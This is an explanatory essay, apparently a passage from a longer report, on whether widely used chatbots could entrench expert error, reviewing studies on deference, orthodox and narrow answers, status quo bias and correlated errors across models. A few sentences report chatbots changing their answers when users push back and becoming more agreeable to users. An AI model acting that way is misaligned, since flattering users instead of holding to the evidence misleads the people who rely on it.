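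This example supports the case for deference, because all ten scientists accept the same 80% estimate and the field still explores both approaches. A chatbot could therefore persuade every scientist of the prevailing view without stopping any of them from testing another approach. But the scientists must know that a second approach exists and roughly how likely it is to succeed. If the chatbot presented the first approach as settled, they would have no reason to switch. Funders and hiring committees must also be willing to reward scientists who take the risk, and they may consult the same chatbot.

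### Why experts should judge for themselves

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that experts should assess the evidence for themselves, because when they defer to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence for the people who rely on them.

Suppose each of five experts is right two times in three about a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. If they judge independently and all say yes, each yes doubles the odds, so the odds of yes are 32 to 1, or about 97%. If four of them repeated the first, the odds are only 2 to 1. An outsider sees five experts agreeing in both cases and can't easily tell which one it is.

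Dellsén argues that experts, like anyone else, may privately trust a better-informed colleague, but what they endorse as experts should reflect their own assessment of the evidence.

Dellsén's claim holds if other things are equal, but often they aren't. An expert who judges alone may judge worse. Suppose one leading specialist is right 80% of the time, while each of the others would be right only 60% of the time without help. A majority vote of five such independent judges is right 68% of the time, so the public would be better off if all five deferred to the leader. It takes 17 of them to match the leader's accuracy. Independence therefore helps most in fields with many competent people, and it may leave a small field worse off for a long time.

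### Deferring about what to do and about what to investigate

A patient deciding what to take for an ulcer and a researcher deciding what to study can both defer to the same experts, but the harms of deferring fall on different people.

A patient who defers to experts gives up very little, because most patients' hunches about pharmacology carry almost no information. Other people lose little too, since one patient's choice of drug rarely adds to medical knowledge. If the experts are wrong, the patient suffers from their mistake, but would usually have done worse by guessing. A researcher who defers about what to investigate may also gain, by avoiding a project that will probably fail, but everyone who would have learned from the result loses. This is Banerjee's herd externality again, and it can be large in research because a single convincing experiment can change how doctors treat millions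 of people.

The same person can defer to experts in one decision and help test their advice in another. A doctor can prescribe the standard drug and also enrol volunteers in a trial of its rival. Parents who let researchers assign their babies to eat or avoid peanuts were laypeople taking part in research. A patient who reports an unexpected side effect adds to the evidence while still following the doctor's advice. The argument about entrenched error is therefore a weak objection to patients following medical advice, but a much stronger one to scientists using the same advice to decide which questions to study.

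### One adviser for both

Patients and researchers draw on the same body of expert opinion, but usually through different people. A patient hears the conclusion from a doctor, while a researcher also hears the doubts, from supervisors, rivals and arguments at conferences. When both ask the same chatbot, the researcher may get an answer suited to the patient, with the conclusion but not the doubts.

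The adviser also tends to speak first, before people have formed a view of their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that followers can end up worse off when the first person is slightly more accurate. Suppose everyone in the line of people with signals that are right two times in three knows that the first person is right 67% of the time. Because that is slightly better than anyone else, they all copy the first person and are wrong 33% of the time. If the first person were right only 66% of the time, the second would trust their own signal, later people would learn from comparing the two choices, and they would end up wrong about 24% of the time.

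If one adviser is much better than the rest and is right 95% of the time, followers err only 5% of the time, compared with 20% in the ordinary cascade. That should be reason enough for patients to defer. Researchers can still lose something by deferring, because five independent signals that all contradicted this adviser would outweigh the adviser's view, with odds of 32 to 1 against 19 to 1. If all five researchers defer and keep quiet, none of them learns that the other four had doubts. The loss depends on how much useful information researchers have that the adviser lacks, which is probably little on a question that a thousand laboratories have studied but may be a lot on a new one.

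In Bala and Goyal's model, an endless line of researchers who each see only their neighbours' results is certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about their initial opinions. But if everyone also sees the results of a "royal family", the family's bad luck can lead the whole population to settle on the worse option. Zollman found that in small networks, having someone at the centre did no harm in itself. The harm came from the number of links, so a fully connected group with no centre did even worse. The royal family is only loosely comparable to a chatbot, because it runs its own experiments, while a chatbot mostly passes on other people's conclusions. Finding out how far the popular chatbots make the same mistakes, and whether a chatbot that learns from its users makes matters worse, would require evidence from outside these models.

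A chatbot's central position could also make it unusually good at breaking cascades. It can show a new trial result to everyone who asks, and cascades are very sensitive to public signals like this. It can also pass on evidence along with conclusions. A researcher in 1985 who heard about the unexplained findings on ulcers as well as the acid theory could have accepted the majority view as more likely to be right and still seen an experiment worth doing.

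A chatbot often can't tell who is asking, so it can't reliably serve both groups by giving patients the conclusion and keeping the doubts for specialists. Credentials are also a poor guide to who will make use of the doubts. Marshall was a trainee in general medicine, so a chatbot that discussed the weaknesses of the acid theory only with qualified gastroenterologists would have withheld them from the person who overturned it.

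## Do chatbots give more orthodox and narrower answers than other sources?

How much harm a shared adviser can do depends on what it tells people. Critics complain that chatbots' answers are orthodox, meaning that they agree with the prevailing view, and narrow, meaning that a large set of answers contains few distinct claims. An answer can be orthodox without being narrow, as when a textbook chapter describes four rival theories before endorsing the prevailing one. On economic questions, most of the models researchers tested chose the experts' favourite answer more often than individual experts did. Models' answers also contained fewer distinct claims than the pages a web search returns, although that gap has been shrinking.

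### Why models lean toward prevailing views

In *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 essay in Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains how each stage of building a model pushes it toward mainstream answers. Common answers have an advantage after the first stage of training, and post-training tends to "collapse many plausible replies into one good, safe, helpful reply". Retrieval can add to the effect, since the first search results on climate science often come from bodies such as NASA. Hausfather thinks this could be good for public debate. He uses "consensus" to mean the answer a model's training has made most likely, rather than a vote of experts. On climate, that answer matches expert opinion because journals, newspapers and government reports mostly agree.

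Post-training is probably the main cause of narrower answers. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, report that earlier research identified it more consistently than any other cause. They compared models before and after post-training in eight families of openly available models. Both versions learned from the same text, so any difference between them must come from post-training. They asked each model for the best response to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics to see which solutions became more or less common. They also found that a specialised model can preserve a broader range of solutions.

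One reason for this narrowing may be that the scoring systems used in post-training favour common arguments. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and other automatic judges on essays about the same public debates. Some essays made an argument that also appeared in other essays, and some made an argument that appeared in no other. On essays by human writers, one reward model favoured the common arguments in 75% of debates and another in 67%. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid unusual arguments. But the common arguments may have been better, since a judge that scored only argument quality also favoured them, in 62% of debates.

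Companies also have commercial and legal reasons for caution. If a chatbot repeats an official guideline that turns out to be wrong, its developer can cite the guideline in its defense, but if the chatbot contradicts the guideline and a patient is harmed, the developer has to defend the advice alone. Hausfather adds that few large businesses would want their brands associated with a model that gives offensive or eccentric answers.

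Chatbots do not always give orthodox answers. When the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether climate change was an urgent threat, it acknowledged the findings of American government agencies but went on to give arguments that Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes as denialist. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) reports that chatbots change their answers on climate questions when users push back. Orthodoxy is therefore a default, and it matters most for people who ask once and accept the answer.

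### Do models have to conform to elite opinion?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in a 2026 blog post, *Do Polymath LLMs Love Big Brother?*, that language models face strong pressure to conform to elite opinion. He compares them to Winston, the character in George Orwell's *1984* whom the state breaks until he sincerely believes what it tells him. Hanson argues that conforming does less damage to someone with a narrow range of opinions. It is much harder for someone who must give detailed opinions on many related subjects, in a community that prizes logic and consistency, because one false belief will keep contradicting the others. Hanson thinks such a person needs a deeper and subtler kind of self-deception, and that language models are in the same position.

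If Hanson is right, a mistaken consensus on one subject could distort a model's reasoning about related subjects. But this can happen only where elite opinion conflicts with strong evidence, and readers will disagree about how often it does.

Peter McCluskey replied to Hanson that the pressure seems modest and is falling. In his experience, early models deferred heavily to mainstream medicine, while recent ones are more open to functional medicine, a movement that many doctors criticize for using poorly tested treatments. He also thinks developers have a good incentive not to force a model into a false position, because making it stupider on one topic makes it stupider on others. He and Hanson both think a false belief would damage a model beyond the topic it concerns, but they disagree about whether companies will notice the damage and avoid it.

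McCluskey's evidence is a personal impression, and the model may only have become more agreeable to users, which would make it sound more open to functional medicine when talking to someone who likes it. Settling the matter requires a large set of questions for which the experts' own answers are known.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The Clark Center for Global Markets regularly asks prominent academic economists to rate their agreement with propositions about trade, taxes, finance and similar subjects on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions, published between 2011 and January 2026. They put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, telling each model to answer as an expert academic economist.

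The 15 models chose the economists' most common answer between 45.2% of the time (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% of the time (Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash). The economists chose it 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the models did so more often. By this measure, most models are more orthodox than the experts they learned from. This is roughly what one should expect of a system that gives the most probable answer, since each economist has a few unusual opinions that the most common answer leaves out.

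Some of this agreement with the panel may arise because the models tend to answer "agree" rather than "strongly agree". They chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time and "agree" 59.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% and 33.3% for the economists. A model that answered "agree" regardless of the economics would match the panel whenever that was the panel's most common answer. Gürdal and Torul also report that the models came within one step of the most common answer between 78% and 97% of the time, but this test is easy to pass. A model that always answered "uncertain" would pass it except when the most common answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

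The models agreed less with the panel when the economists were divided. They seemed to do worse on propositions published after 2019, but about 74% of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain. They conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic, because if 40% of economists choose "agree" and 35% choose "uncertain", even an excellent economist will often miss the most common answer.

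The models' confidence is more worrying, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8 for the economists. On the most contested groups of questions, the models matched the economists' favourite answer less than 40% of the time but still reported high confidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly lowered its stated confidence when the economists were divided, while Grok 4.1 barely did. On health, education and welfare, the models agreed with 72% of propositions on average, whereas the economists agreed 40% of the time. Someone who asked a chatbot about those subjects could easily conclude that economists are more united than they are.

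In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) had models make policy decisions on people's behalf. When the models gave more weight to people's long-term interests, their decisions moved closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but toward the models' own default positions on topics without clear agreement. So when experts are divided, a model's decisions may still favor one side, and this may reflect its training more than the state of the debate.

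Gürdal and Torul's data also bear on Hanson's claim about elites. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed with Nobel laureates more closely than with the other economists, but only by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. Thirteen also leaned toward market-oriented economists over interventionist ones. These effects are real but small, which fits McCluskey's description better than Hanson's. But the panel includes only elite economists, so the data cannot show how the models treat anyone outside the elite.

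### Old policies and new ones

A model might also favour whatever already exists, regardless of what experts think of it. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, summarized in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). In one of their questions, a political staffer asks whether to require wind turbines to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the researchers reworded the question so that the pause was already in force and the staffer was considering repeal, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

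ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, varying the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. It presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which gave 28,800 responses. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time if the plan already existed and about 34% of the time if it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so the bias seems to be common to all six.

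A chatbot that judged only the trade-off would have given the same answer both times. A sensible human adviser might not, because people have already chosen the existing policy once, and repealing it takes time and upsets those who have planned around it. The result would be more damaging if people showed less of the bias than models do, and on moral dilemmas they apparently do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. That tendency could explain some of the Waterloo result, because in the turbine example "no" means leaving things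 alone in both versions.

The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where most people already buy them, than to users in Canada. In both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them. This suggests that chatbots' recommendations follow changing practice but lag behind it. If chatbots treat medical guidelines as they treat policies, they would be slow to recommend changing a guideline like the old advice on peanuts. The researchers did not test this, and Wynes suggests that favouring the status quo may be good for proven medical advice.

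### Counting distinct claims

Agreement with experts doesn't show how much else a chatbot mentions. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers. They chose 155 topics, among them nuclear weapons, free speech, the Falklands War and K-pop. For each topic they gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. Another model split these into 70 million claims. Their software grouped two claims together only if each implied the other, so "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial would count as two distinct claims.

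Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. Simply counting the distinct claims would be misleading, because a model that makes a claim once in 10,000 answers has hardly made it available. The formula is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of all statements that make a particular claim and the sum runs over all the distinct claims.

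Suppose a model makes four distinct claims about a topic.

- If each accounts for 25% of its statements, the diversity is exactly 4.
- If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the sum comes to 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6.
- If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, the diversity is about 1.2.

The last model can make all four claims, but someone who uses it will nearly always get the same one. On this measure, a score of 200 means effectively twice as much variety as a score of 100.

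Comparing samples of the same size would make a narrow source look closer in diversity to a broad one than it is, because a broad source's rare claims take longer to turn up. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was and trimmed the more complete ones. For comparison, they applied the same method to up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. These pages were a much less complete sample than the models' answers, so the web is more diverse than its reported score indicates.

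### Narrower than a web search, but broadening

Every model scored lower for diversity than the Google pages. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621, about 16% below the Google pages' average of 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly says that GPT-5 gives 18.7% less varied information. That figure is how much higher the Google pages scored than GPT-5. Most models scored far below GPT-5. Wright and colleagues estimate an average of about 940 for models that answered from memory and 1,600 for models that used retrieval.

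Retrieval makes answers considerably more varied, even though Hausfather counts it among the reasons that models stick to the mainstream. These can both be true because ten pages from respectable institutions may agree on the main point and still mention many different details. The benefit also depended on what the search found. Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, and retrieval helped more on American topics than on those of most other countries. On country-specific topics, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language version for five of the eight countries tested, and the local version was not significantly ahead for any country.

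Small models scored about 400 points higher on diversity than large ones, after allowing for differences between model versions. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same standard account.

Diversity rose substantially between late 2022 and 2025 in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains. This contradicts the critics' simplest claim, that each generation of models is narrower than the last. The study included no model released after August 2025. GPT-5 needed less than a fifth more diversity to match the Google score, so a newer model may already have done it. That score is a minimum for the web's diversity, so matching it wouldn't prove that a model is as varied as the web.

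The comparison is also better evidence about the public than about any one person, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about K-pop. A reader who opens only the first result may meet fewer distinct claims than one who gets a long answer from a chatbot. But a thousand people who click on different results will together learn a wider range of things than a thousand people who ask the same chatbot. This difference between groups matters more for the argument about entrenched error, because a field needs only a few people who have come across the neglected idea.

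### Arguments in public debates

Kim and colleagues compared how varied people's and AI models' arguments were on contested questions. They collected 1,039 short essays that the *New York Times* had published in 195 debates, and asked models from five companies to answer the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models.

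In one debate, about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should maintain basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote that hygiene standards differ between cultures, that advertising sustains an obsession that began in the nineteenth century, or that religious purification rituals are about more than psychology.

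This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Kim and colleagues took one representative argument from each model, which removes most of the variety within a model's own answers. The newspaper had also invited the human writers to debate and presumably wanted them to differ, so five people chosen at random might have repeated each other more. But the models were also narrower in a comparison with longer essays from the *Boston Review*, where 78.6% of human arguments and 18.4% of model arguments were unique. A similar gap appeared in the magazine's six most recent forums, which some of the models could not have seen in training.

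The models' arguments were much more varied when Kim and colleagues asked for a set of essays as different as possible, with between 45% and 82% of each model's main arguments being unique. But many were arguments that no human writer had made, and a typical model produced only about half of the human ones. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by only one.

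### Lost minority views, or less noise?

A lower diversity score can be an improvement. Hill-Shannon diversity doesn't measure truth, so a model would score higher if it sometimes called Claude Shannon the father of quantum theory. Some of the extra variety on the web is surely mistakes, and the same may be true of small models, which tend to get more facts wrong than large ones. Wright and colleagues accept that diversity has to be judged together with accuracy. Peter and colleagues say that narrower output isn't a problem in itself, since post-training is supposed to make answers more accurate and less toxic.

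Noise can't be the whole explanation, because models are also narrow when every possible answer is correct. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models produced only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. These omissions are harmless for most purposes, but they show that a model can leave out correct answers simply because another answer is more standard.

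Neither experiment involved a dispute about the facts. The *New York Times* essays come closer, because the models most often missed arguments that only one writer had made, but Kim and colleagues did not judge whether those arguments were good. TU Dortmund's *New study on ChatGPT's climate narrative* gives a more specific example, from a sociological study of ChatGPT's stories about climate change. It reports that the stories agreed with the scientific consensus but covered only some parts of the current debate. The stories got the science right, and most of what they left out was discussion of the social side of climate change.

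Whether omitting minority claims does harm depends on the reader. Suppose the web contains 100 minority claims about a disease, and five of them are true. A chatbot that omits 80 at random will, on average, drop 76 false claims and four true ones. A patient is probably better off without those 80, but a researcher looking for neglected ideas would miss four of the five true ones.

Models omit some kinds of claims more often than others. Omitting those with the weakest evidence could remove most of the false claims and keep nearly all the true ones, but omitting the rarest would disproportionately exclude new discoveries, since every discovery starts out in a handful of papers. The studies so far can't show which is happening, because they count claims without checking which are true. A better test would use models trained only on text from before some past controversy was settled, and count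 how often they mentioned the minority claims that turned out to be right.

The models can still produce most of what they leave out by default. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the five models together recovered about two-thirds of the rarest human arguments when asked for variety. But users have to suspect that something is missing before they ask for it, and a short, confident answer gives them little reason to suspect that.

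## How far do errors line up when millions consult the same few models?

A user who suspects that a chatbot has left something out or got something wrong can ask another company's chatbot. This check is useful only if the two chatbots tend to make different mistakes. On most tests, models make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of 9 to 21 models carries about as much information as two or three independent sources. There is much less evidence on how far users adopt these shared mistakes.

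### Why a crowd can be more accurate than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is worth trusting. The modern form of his jury theorem concerns a group answering a yes-or-no question. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members make mistakes independently of one another, the majority's probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

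If advisers err independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. The majority rarely fails because most advisers would have to err on the same question. Nine copies of one adviser who is right 80% of the time all make the same errors, so their majority vote is still right only 80% of the time.

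When each member is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that larger groups are more likely to be wrong. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. Accuracy is this low on some questions because the available evidence misleads nearly everyone who looks at it. In 1985, for example, polling more doctors about the cause of ulcers would only have made the acid theory look better supported.

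### How many independent sources is a group worth?

Real advisers are neither strangers to one another nor exact copies. Statisticians describe what lies in between with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if one source's errors give no clue to another's, and 1 if their errors rise and fall in step. The effective number of independent sources is how many fully independent sources would carry as much information as a group of *N* correlated ones:

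*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each of *N* estimates has an error with variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/*N*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, it becomes (σ²/*N*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). Dividing σ² by this variance gives the formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 book on surveys by the statistician Leslie Kish.

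Two cases show how quickly correlation eats up a group.

- Ten copies of one model with *r* = 0.68 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 sources.
- Three rival models with *r* = 0.77 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 sources.

Adding more sources soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/*r*. A million copies of one model at *r* = 0.68 count as 1.5 sources, fewer than three people at *r* = 0.2, who count as 2.1. The copies are not perfectly correlated because the software usually chooses its words partly at random.

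The formula leaves out any error that all the sources share on every question. If they all overestimate by ten points, their average is also ten points too high.

### Giving the same wrong answer

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied this idea to software in a paper on "algorithmic monoculture". They proved that when several firms adopt the same hiring algorithm, the overall quality of their hires can fall, even if the algorithm judges applicants better than any single firm does. The term now also covers reliance on several very similar models.

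In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

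Models from the same company agreed more than others, but switching companies did not guarantee a second opinion. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and design. So as models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more alike.

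Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

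The figure of 0.68 for copies comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested small, openly available models on questions designed around popular misconceptions. In the main experiment, ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was right. The market's favourite was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and using 40 copies did not help. Models from four different companies were less alike, with an average correlation of 0.40. Questions about misconceptions may exaggerate all these figures, because models learn misconceptions from the same text.

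Begin and colleagues also examined the cause by comparing versions of a model from before and after a common kind of post-training, in which developers show the model pairs of answers and train it toward the one that people or other models preferred. In a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), this training raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it also made the remaining mistakes more uniform, raising the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75.

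### Forecasts and their errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, and their outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro puts the typical correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

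The three models count as 1.2 sources by the formula. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the maximum for any number of models with that correlation.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Spiro took the human range from a 2014 paper and did not measure it on the Metaculus questions. Spiro's definition of error also produces high correlations by itself, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and scatter their guesses independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. People's errors might also have been highly correlated if scored this way. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

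The training text of some models may also have included the outcomes. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation barely changed. But leaked outcomes can badly distort such tests. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 prediction-market questions. The large commercial models' lead over small ones shrank from 36% to 9% when the test was limited to questions resolved after every model's training.

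### Newer models

The models Spiro used were already old in 2026. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared newer ones on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4's differed more. These results can't be compared with the 0.77 because they measure the similarity of forecasts, not of errors.

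The widest recent test of correlated errors is Chen's (2026) *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The correlation was only slightly lower for models from different companies than for models from the same company.

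Chen also argues that the average correlation is the wrong measure, because it doesn't determine how often every model fails at once. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs would predict. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong. When graduate-level science questions were asked without a list of options, as a chatbot user would ask them, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of them. The rate of shared failure is more relevant to entrenched error than the average correlation, since a user who compares two models can still catch a mistake that only one of them makes.

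Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, against a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

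Agreement among these models was a poor guide to the truth. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, where independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A user who sees nine matching answers can't tell from the agreement whether they are right. Independent advisers would disagree more than most people expect. In the example with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two dissent in 61% of cases. It is therefore somewhat suspicious when a large panel of imperfect advisers almost never splits.

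Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours the people because their own majority defined the right answers, so any error that most of them shared was counted as correct.

Other tests have found both higher and lower correlations. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges checked product information for online shops. Their average correlation was 0.36, yet the panel still outperformed each of its members. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average correlation of only about 0.25 between the text answers of openly available models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although weaker models in the same test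 were almost interchangeable. That test used 62 tasks, too few to rule out a true correlation of about 0.35 between Claude and Gemini.

| Test | Sources | Average *r* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 4 different models | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Forecasts (Spiro) | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
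| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (Chen) | 15 models | 0.38–0.46 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Product information (*SynthAVE*) | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| True and false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 15 models | 0.25 | 3.3 |

Excluding the copies and the two small groups of three and four models, a panel is equivalent to between 2 and 3.5 independent sources. But almost none of these tests used questions that specialists themselves had gotten wrong, which are the ones critics care about.

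### Are the models alike, or are some questions just hard?

Two models can fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones wrong. Within each half, the models' errors are independent. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 9%. Instead, both are wrong on about 15%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.3.

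Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to the whole line of research in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their objection carries some weight because Garg worked on the leaderboard study and Raghavan was one of the two researchers who started the subject. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so an especially tempting wrong answer counted as a hard item. On the Stanford leaderboard, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

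That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the baseline's estimate of how hard each question is comes from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, questions that all of them missed looked hard, and no excess agreement remained. When they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. Monoculture is therefore harder to detect the more complete it is. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave the Stanford case open, but conclude that some monoculture in the Hugging Face data is real, because the models cluster by who built them rather than by what they are good at.

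The objection is a good answer to anyone who treats 60% agreement as proof that companies are building clones, but it is less reassuring for users. Someone who gets the same wrong answer from three chatbots is no better off for learning that the question was hard. This baseline would also count a mistaken expert consensus as difficulty. If chatbots had existed in 1985, they would all have attributed ulcers to acid, and the analysis would have classed the question as hard and found no excess agreement.

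Critics need to know whether models share errors that people judging on their own would not. To measure how hard each item is for people, Kohli uses the amount of disagreement among the 100 people who labelled it. Sorting the items into three levels of difficulty explained 6.8% of how far the panel fell short of independent judges. Sorting them into ten levels explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the task. These results suggest that most of the shared error comes from the models rather than the difficulty of the items, though they cover only judgements about pairs of sentences.

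### Do users take over the errors?

Correlated models would do little harm if people ignored their mistakes. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed those mistakes, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro compared the forecasters' collective estimates from before that month with those from just after January 2023 to see whether they had moved toward the three models' later estimates.

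The forecasters' collective estimate had moved toward the models' estimates, but it had also moved toward the eventual outcome, as estimates normally do when news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro found that the forecasters had closed about 2% of the gap between themselves and the models, with a range of uncertainty from −3% to 7%. This is a weak null result, because a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as the one observed only 23% of the time. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months, and GPT-4o and the other two models did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also among the people least likely to copy a chatbot, since their collective estimate was far more accurate than any of the three models'.

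Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the forecasters had tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, most of all in technology. This may be chance, since the comparison covers only five categories. If the pattern holds up, the models learned their biases from people, and the danger is that someone with a mistaken hunch will take a model's matching answer as independent confirmation.

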